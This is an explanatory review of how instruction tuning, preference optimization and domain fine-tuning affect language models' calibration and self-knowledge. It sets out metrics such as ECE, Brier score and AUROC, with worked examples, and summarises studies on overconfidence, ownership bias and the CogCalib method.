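# Why capability-focused fine-tuning can leave a model's self-knowledge unchanged or worse

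## What self-knowledge means in a language model and how it is measured

Self-knowledge in a language model is its ability to tell what it knows or can do from what it does not know or cannot do. Researchers cannot observe this ability directly, so they infer it by collecting a model's answers and a measure of its confidence in each, grading the answers, and checking how well the confidence matches the grades. Psychologists call the same ability in people metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, lists metacognition as a faculty separate from reasoning and memory, and notes large gaps in the tests available for it.

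Developers fine-tune models, or train them further after the long initial phase, mostly to make them better at tasks. Fine-tuning can raise the share of right answers while making the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers are right. A doctor who relies on the tuned model then meets fewer errors but gets less warning of those that remain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks' probabilities had become less trustworthy even as the networks made fewer classification errors, and linked the change to model capacity and newer training techniques. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue from their reading of a scattered literature that progress on short factual questions has come mostly from language models holding more facts, and little from their getting better at recognizing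 the limits of what they know. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) judge in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that the effect of later training on metacognition is not yet well established.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to assign a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not consistently answer requests.

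Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant, in the simplest case through more next-token training on sample requests and good responses. Developers often release a base model alongside an "instruct" version that has been through instruction tuning and later stages, so comparing them shows only the combined effect of all those stages. Domain fine-tuning is further training on material from one field, such as medicine.

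Preference optimization trains the model toward answers that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second network that predicts people's ratings) scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers and training reinforces the high-scoring ones, commonly with the PPO algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of human ratings. The model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, the check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In practice, developers combine these stages and repeat some of them.

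### Calibration, discrimination, faithfulness and abstention

Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, and vice versa. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A is 90% confident in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones. Model A has the lower calibration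 error, but only Model B's confidence would help someone decide which answers to check.

Faithfulness is agreement between the confidence a model states and its own internal uncertainty. The truth of the answer does not enter into it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines it for a response as

faithfulness = 1 − the average, over the assertions in the response, of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

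Decisiveness and intrinsic confidence both run from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is how firmly the model words an assertion, and intrinsic confidence is high when the model would rarely contradict that assertion if asked again. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 attempts and adds that it is 95% sure. Its stated confidence is faithful because it matches how often the model gives that answer, but Sydney is wrong. Faithfulness alone therefore does not protect users from consistent errors.

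Abstention is the behaviour of declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It depends on discrimination and on where the model sets its threshold. A model that declines everything makes no errors, so a fall in the error rate after tuning may mean only that the model now declines more often. Yona and colleagues illustrate the effect of weak discrimination with a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it has to discard 52% of its correct answers.

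### Where the confidence comes from

Each of these properties needs a confidence figure for each answer, and there are several ways to get one.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. In a multiple-choice test, it is the probability of the answer's letter, such as "B". For free-form answers, Cacioli averages the log-probabilities of the tokens so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. The method's weakness is that it splits the probability of one meaning between different phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

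P(True) measures a model's confidence in its own answer. The model first answers a question, then receives the question and its answer and classifies the answer as true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers, such as "I'm 70% sure." Measuring it requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it is the form that ordinary users see. It is also coarse. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 75% of the figures on a 0–100 scale fell on three values.

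Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share of all answers as the model's confidence. This share measures how consistent the answers are, whether or not the most common one is correct.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists probes on attention heads, hidden layers and single neurons. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but not whether the model uses that information.

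These methods can give different results for the same model. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that confidence from token probabilities usually separates right from wrong answers better than verbalized confidence does. A finding that tuning "hurt confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured.

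### Three measures and a worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here group k holds nₖ of the N answers, aₖ is the share of those answers that are correct, and cₖ is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero. The result depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped. Some studies use groups that cover equal ranges of confidence, and others use groups with equal numbers of answers.

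The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is again best. Calibration and discrimination both affect it, and so does plain accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

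AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, values for factual question answering are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

For example, a model might answer the same 100 questions before and after tuning. Before tuning, it gives 80% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 of them right. It gives 40% confidence on the other 50 and gets 20 right. After tuning, it gives 95% confidence on all 100 and gets 70 right.

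| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Before tuning, the ECE is zero because accuracy equals confidence in both groups. For the Brier score, the 80% group contributes 40 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.8² = 8 and the 40% group contributes 20 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.4² = 12. The total is 20 over 100 answers, so the score is 0.20. For AUROC, the 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs and ties in 1,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. After tuning, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

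Tuning damaged the model's stated confidence in two ways, one easier to repair than the other. First, the confidence is 25 points too high. Anyone with a few marked answers can correct this by reading every "95%" as 70%, which brings the ECE back to zero. Second, the model gives every answer the same confidence, so relabelling that number cannot separate the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. Before tuning, a cautious user could act only on the 80% answers and be wrong one time in five. Afterwards, the user cannot use stated confidence to pick out a safer subset, and the error rate is 30%. The model's token probabilities might still vary usefully from question to question, even though its stated confidence does not.

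AUROC, too, has a flaw in before-and-after comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that it mixes how well a model monitors its answers with how well it performs the task. If tuning removes the errors that were easy to spot, the harder ones remain, and AUROC can drop even though the model's confidence is no worse on any given question. Psychologists correct for task performance with a ratio called meta-d′/d′. Cacioli abandoned this ratio for open-ended questions, where its assumptions fail, and instead measured the fraction of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. Among four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters tested on the trivia set TriviaQA, the least accurate answered 48% of questions correctly and its confidence removed 30% of that uncertainty, compared with 63% and 15% for the most accurate. On another question set, accuracy was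 unrelated to how much uncertainty the confidence removed. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and marking errors can look like differences in self-knowledge. Cacioli had to withdraw a stronger claim of an inverse relation after finding that the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers.

### Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Log loss, the objective of pretraining, is such a rule. Say an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model gives it probability p. The loss is −log p if the answer is right and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

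−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

and the derivative is zero exactly where p = q. With q at 0.7 and natural logarithms, a probability of 0.7 costs 0.61 on average and a probability of 0.95 costs 0.93. Overconfidence is expensive. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule too, which is why some later methods build it into a reward.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single tokens to whole texts. It considers all texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, and a simple adjustment that multiplies their probabilities by a common factor s, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. If these texts are more frequent in the model's output than in real text, lowering their probabilities reduces the loss, and if they are less frequent, raising their probabilities does. The gap between the two frequencies equals the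 slope of the loss at s = 1. Training that has reached a local minimum has therefore closed the gap, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the reasoning to the meaning of answers, measuring confidence by repeated sampling. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by reducing that 70%, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Their theory also requires that the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will divide among meanings. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. In more than 650 tests on models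 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, including small ones, and their calibration error showed no correlation with their accuracy. This kind of calibration appears to come from the training objective and to depend little on capability.

Low log loss does not make a model good at detecting its own errors. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that has learned nothing about the language and gives every text equal probability also passes their calibration test. The argument also covers only questions that resemble the training text.

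Supervised tuning on sample responses still uses log loss, but RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not. Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect calibration from these methods, though their theory does not rule it out. For example, a model might give 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, and those might be the true chances. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, sampling in proportion to those probabilities gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always giving the likelier answer gets 0.60. Training on that reward therefore moves the probability of the likelier answer toward 100%, while its chance of being right stays at 60%. The reward also discourages abstaining, because a guess with any chance of success has a positive expected score and "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

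### The 2022 experiments

The modern study of the subject starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at the AI company Anthropic studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Across the tasks in one large test collection, however, calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy. The good results also depended on format, since accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

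The team then introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, and applied it to the models' own answers in trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and code. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall. On short-answer tasks, the model's judgments improved further when it saw several of its other attempts before judging an answer.

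The last set of experiments tested whether a model can learn to judge a question before answering it. The researchers drew 30 answers from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the label, and called the resulting probability P(IK). The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Its results on other tasks were uneven, with 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on word problems and 0.61 on story completion, where it gave nearly every item a low P(IK). Training on story completion as well raised the story-completion score to 0.85. Although the training had never included source material, adding the relevant encyclopedia article to the prompt raised P(IK) from 18%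 to 78% for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame.

A model could do all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test for that, the team took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and compared them on questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer, 0.46 against 0.41 for one and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other. So P(IK) partly reflected what the particular model knew, though it may well have mostly reflected how hard the question was.

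Kadavath and colleagues looked at fine-tuned assistants only briefly. An RLHF model appeared badly miscalibrated, but flattening its probabilities with one fixed temperature largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature adjustment could fix.

These results are compatible with three accounts of how later training affects self-knowledge. Self-knowledge may improve with capability, in which case stronger models should discriminate better between their correct and incorrect answers without being trained to. It may survive fine-tuning but no longer show in stated confidence, which would get worse even though token probabilities, repeated sampling or probes could still recover the signal. Or it may need its own training, in which case accuracy would rise while discrimination stayed flat or fell, and only an objective that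 rewards accurate confidence would improve discrimination.

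## Instruction tuning: base models compared with their chat versions

When researchers give a base model and its chat version the same questions, the chat version usually answers more of them correctly, but its token probabilities nearly always match its accuracy less well. This suggests that self-knowledge does not simply grow with capability.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence. Two plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer letter with how often that letter was right, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects and has four options per question. The probabilities generally matched these frequencies before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams written for people, so the training had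 hardly changed what the model knew. OpenAI published no details of its training method and no results for the stages in between, so the plots cannot show which step made the match worse.

### Separating the training from the chat format

A chat version differs from its base model in two ways. Training has changed its weights, and users reach it through a chat template, markup that divides the text into user and assistant turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). They tested each as a base model, as a tuned model given plain text, and as a tuned model given the chat template. They measured confidence on MMLU as the probability of the answer letter.

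| | Accuracy, average of six | ECE, average of six | Accuracy, Gemma 3 4B | ECE, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 57.0% | 0.384 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 58.1% | 0.421 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so most of the rise in ECE came from the training. Accuracy and ECE rose in all six models, but by very different amounts. ECE for Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 0.057 to 0.109. The smaller Gemma model was the extreme case. It was wrong on 42% of questions and had an ECE of 0.42, which means it assigned nearly 100% probability to almost every answer it chose.

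Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options of a question, but the figures in the table look like ECE for the chosen answer alone. A model that always put 100% on one letter and 0% on the other three, and was right 58% of the time, would have a four-option ECE of about 0.21, half the reported value. The figures in the rest of the study do fit the four-option description, so they have a different meaning, because three of every four answers the model judges are wrong.

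In those later experiments, the researchers asked the models directly for their confidence in each of the four options, one at a time. They used three methods: P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". With all three, all six chat models were worse calibrated than their base versions.

A low ECE in the base model did not always mean that it could judge answers. Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B had a P(True) ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Exactly one option in four is right, so answering "25%" every time would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. By this measure, the base model had almost no discrimination for tuning to reduce. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099, so it could tell right options from wrong ones.

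### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models are overconfident specifically in their own answers. To test this, they showed a tuned model a question and an answer, with the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, a difference they call ownership bias. The difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the verbal scale.

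The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the model had not chosen most of these answers itself. The bias therefore seems to depend on the answer's position in the conversation. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" against "the answer"), which may account for some of the effect. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have made the user's answers look better instead. The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give.

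Ownership bias also appeared outside multiple choice. The average gap was between 7 and 20 points on grade-school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and an open-ended version of MMLU. In GPT-5.2, the one closed model in the study, the gap was 8 to 22 points on MMLU. But in Llama 3.1 70B, moving the answer changed the stated percentage by only 1.5 points on the original exam.

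These results suggest an easy remedy that requires no retraining. After the model answers, the user can present that answer as their own and ask the model how confident it is in it. The table gives the average ECE over all four options.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

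The remedy brought the verbal scale's calibration error below the base models' level and the error for percentages most of the way back to it, but the error for P(True) remained about twice as large as before tuning. The remaining errors were also large in absolute terms. The Brier score for percentages was 0.352, far worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by always saying "25%". The confidences for a question's four options should add up to 100%, but their sum was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. It had been between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn.

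With the answer placed in the user's turn, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.394 for its stated percentages, compared with 0.173 for the base model. Whether the answer appears as the model's own therefore explains little of the increase in error after tuning. The study does not report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so some of the average improvement from moving the answer may come from lower confidence on all answers. That would not help a user pick out the wrong ones.

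### Which kinds of training break calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues put their argument that pretraining removes easily fixed miscalibration into exact form. Let c be the share of a model's 50 sampled answers to a question that have the most common meaning, and let a be how often that leading answer is right on questions with that share. Suppose the model multiplied the probability of every wording of the leading answer by eᵗ on those questions, then rescaled all probabilities to sum to one. Its expected log loss would change by

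log(1 − c + c · eᵗ) − a · t

The slope of the loss at t = 0 is c − a, so an overconfident model (c > a) can reduce its loss by making t slightly negative. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense, with c equal to a at every level of confidence, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

Real pretraining is only assumed to achieve these gains. The assumption is plausible only where the model can predict, before it starts answering, how its answers will divide among meanings, because making a "Paris" answer less likely already means adjusting the first token's probability. The researchers tested this on base Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training a small add-on to each model to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. Calibration was better for the models and answer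 styles where the add-on learned to do this well.

Supervised tuning keeps the log loss that the theory relies on, whereas DPO does not. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version with supervised tuning only, and a version with both supervised tuning and DPO. The supervised version's calibration stayed fairly close to the base model's, while the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. One lineage is weak evidence, but the result fits the wider pattern in their experiments, where many chat models were overconfident.

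Calibration can also fail without any tuning. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples than that accuracy warranted. The chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level ones. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a chat version that reasons first would therefore mix the effects of reasoning and training. To avoid this, the researchers had to discard some supposedly one-word answers, because certain models, especially from the Qwen family, reasoned even when told not to.

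### Confidence in languages absent from the tuning data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, got a less reassuring result for supervised tuning. They tuned three base models, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on public collections of instructions and responses, without preference optimization or reinforcement learning. They then tested the tuned models on translated versions of MMLU in 42 languages and on a related exam in 29.

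Tuning made the models more confident in Yoruba, which the tuning data did not contain, but their accuracy did not change. Averages over all languages are more mixed, because accuracy improved somewhat. The table gives results on the 42-language exam after tuning on OpenHermes, one of the collections.

| | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 |
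| Mistral 7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 |

On the other exam, Mistral 7B actually became slightly better calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.150 to 0.132.

Training with log loss can harm calibration even though the theory says it should not, most likely because the theory covers only questions resembling the training data. Supervised tuning reduces the loss on sample conversations but does not penalize overconfidence on a Yoruba exam. The two studies also measured different things, since Huang and colleagues compared the probabilities of listed options, while Nakkiran and colleagues counted repeated answers to open questions. Supervised tuning may therefore be fairly harmless on familiar material but still cause overconfidence elsewhere.

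Huang and colleagues reduced the problem with label smoothing, which takes 10% of the target probability from the next token in the sample response and spreads it evenly over all tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, this cut the ECE after tuning from 0.317 to 0.044, with accuracy almost unchanged at 37.0%. It required no extra data in the neglected languages. Label smoothing generally makes probabilities less extreme, and the study did not measure whether it also improved discrimination.

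### Stated confidence: the 2023 result and the 2026 results

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported more encouraging results for tuned models. When ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat answered short factual questions, their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.078 with answer probabilities and 0.024 with stated confidence. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often helped further. On science questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.219 with answer probabilities to 0.056 with four guesses. Results for Llama 2 were mixed.

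This does not directly contradict the finding that tuning makes stated confidence worse, because Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence within tuned models, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared tuned models with base models. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison within tuned models, using newer models and a prompt from the 2023 study. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

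*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice exams. Tuning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in all nine model-exam pairs but improved the ECE of stated confidence in six. Even so, the ECE of stated confidence at best matched that of token probabilities.

Much of the disagreement comes from which answers the models had to judge. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four. Take a model that picks the right option 82% of the time and states the same confidence whatever answer it sees:

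| Confidence stated every time | ECE on chosen answers (82% right) | ECE on all four options (25% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.65 |

Raising confidence from 50% to 90% greatly improves the score in the first column and greatly worsens it in the second, though the model has learned nothing about its answers. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern after tuning. On a grade-school science exam, its accuracy stayed at 82.2% while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, and its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.085. On MMLU, where the tuned model was right 68% of the time, a similar rise in confidence increased ECE from 0.166 to 0.237.

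The prompt also matters. In the main 2023 method, the model gave its answer and confidence together, whereas both 2026 comparisons of base and chat models asked for confidence in a separate step. Tian and colleagues tried the separate step with ChatGPT and got worse results. On science questions, its ECE was 0.234 when it gave both together, 0.340 when it gave confidence separately, and 0.256 using its answer probabilities. Differences in procedure may also explain why two studies got opposite results for Qwen2.5 7B's chat version on MMLU. Tan and colleagues found its stated confidence better calibrated than its token probabilities (0.197 against 0.257), while Proskurina and colleagues found it worse (0.298 against 0.213).

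The 2023 study also compared stated confidence with a weaker baseline. Token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer from only ten samples. For Claude they used the default sampling settings, which drop unlikely tokens and so tend to make the samples agree more than samples from the model's full probabilities would. Multiple-choice exams also avoid the problem that one answer can be phrased in several ways, so the probability of a letter is a cleaner measure and harder for stated confidence to beat.

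Even where stated confidence is better calibrated, it may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, switching from answer probabilities to stated confidence cut the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but a measure of accuracy on the model's most confident answers also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793. Part of that fall may reflect lower accuracy overall, because the probability method also picked the most common of ten answers. Tan and colleagues found a similar split in the chat version of Olmo 2 7B. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than its token probabilities (0.205 against 0.212) but a worse Brier score (0.272 against 0.247). Over three successive stages of tuning, the ECE of the model's token probabilities worsened from 0.163 to 0.196 and then 0.212, while that of its stated confidence improved from 0.300 to 0.227 and then 0.205.

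The averages for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that its stated confidence was already insensitive to difficulty before tuning, and that tuning mostly raised it. Across the three exams used by Proskurina and colleagues, the base model's accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%, but its average stated confidence only from 47% to 49%. After tuning, accuracy ranged from 68% to 82% and stated confidence from 90% to 92%, with the highest confidence on the hardest exam. These averages don't show how well the model separated easy from hard questions within an exam. The tuned model's token probabilities did respond to difficulty, spreading most widely over the answer options on the hardest exam. Its internal confidence signal may also survive tuning, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence-related directions found in base models' activations still shift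 the confidence their chat versions state.

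## Domain fine-tuning: familiar material, new facts and medical models

A model usually knows much of a field's material before domain fine-tuning begins. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that training on questions a model can already answer makes it overconfident, while training on questions it cannot yet answer keeps its confidence closer to its accuracy.

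### Sorting training questions by what the model knows

Wang and colleagues sorted the questions with SliCK, a method that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). The model answers each question under ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples. For each prompt, it gives one answer by always taking the most likely token and 16 more by random sampling.

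| Category | Likeliest-token answers | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right under all ten prompts | Any result |
| Maybe known | Right under some prompts | Any result |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

Wang and colleagues kept only the questions at the two extremes, highly known and unknown. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, raising the share of known questions from zero to 100% across the sets. They tuned the instruct version of Llama 3 8B on each set. Training on sets with more known questions left the model with a higher expected calibration error (ECE), both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other exams. Accuracy followed no regular trend. The calibration pattern held for three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and for a free-answer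 version of the medical exam MedMCQA.

The training curves show where the gap comes from. Accuracy and confidence rose together in training on unknown questions, but with known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% in both its right and wrong answers. It was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Both figures are for tuned models, so they do not show whether either kind of training improved on the starting model.

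On a multiple-choice test, a model guessing at random would pick the right letter in some of its 170 attempts. When a model never gets an "unknown" question right, it must be consistently choosing a wrong option. Training on these questions therefore corrects firm mistakes more than it fills gaps in knowledge.

### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

Fine-tuning on questions and answers uses the same log loss (cross-entropy) as pretraining. When the model gives the correct answer probability p, the loss is −log p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. Training therefore keeps raising p even when the model already chooses the right answer. The table shows two invented training questions at three points in training.

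| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known question:** probability of correct answer | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Model's choice | Right | Right | Right |
| **Unknown question:** probability of correct answer | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the favoured wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Loss | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model's choice | Wrong | Right | Right |

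On the known question, the model's confidence rises by 19 points and its answer never changes. On the unknown question, its confidence in its answer first drops from 0.70 to 0.45, then rises to 0.90, by which point it has switched to the correct answer.

The higher confidence is harmful when it spreads to questions outside the training set. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly before tuning, with an average confidence of 80%. If training on questions it can already answer raises its confidence to 95% but its accuracy to only 82%, it becomes 13 points overconfident.

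As in instruction tuning, log loss penalizes overconfidence only on material like the training set. If researchers select only training questions that the model answers correctly, 100% confidence is calibrated for that set but far too high for a test that includes questions the model gets wrong. Part of the effect therefore comes from how the questions were selected. Ordinary training sets include both kinds of question, but a similar pressure toward overconfidence should appear once a model has learned nearly all the answers in a small set.

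Removing known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on the science exam ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA.

### CogCalib: a different loss for known questions

Wang and colleagues' own method, CogCalib, keeps the known questions but limits how far they can raise confidence. The loss for each question is

−log p + I · α · (calibration term)

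where α sets the strength of the calibration term. I is 1 if the question counts as known and 0 if it doesn't, so unknown questions keep the ordinary loss. The researchers tried three calibration terms: label smoothing, a variant of it that tolerates moderate differences between the scores of the options, and a term that favours more spread-out probabilities.

Running SliCK repeatedly during training would be too slow, so CogCalib treats a question as known when its current loss is below a threshold. The threshold has to change as the model learns, so CogCalib regularly resets it to the value that best separates the model's current right and wrong answers on a few hundred held-out questions. Training starts with a short phase of ordinary fine-tuning, because otherwise a known answer in an unfamiliar style could have a high loss. CogCalib sorted known from unknown questions with about 99%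 accuracy on multiple-choice questions and 84% on free-answer ones.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing as the calibration term. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun or gap in a sentence refers to, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions. Temperature scaling, the usual way to correct calibration after training, divides the model's raw scores by one fixed number.

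| | Accuracy, ordinary → CogCalib | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% → 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% → 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% → 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% → 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% → 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

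The benefit partly carried over to other subjects. After tuning on OpenBookQA, the model's ECE on psychology questions was 0.234 with the ordinary loss and 0.148 with CogCalib. After tuning on MedMCQA, the version that favours spread-out probabilities cut the ECE on general health questions from 0.165 to 0.094, and accuracy rose slightly.

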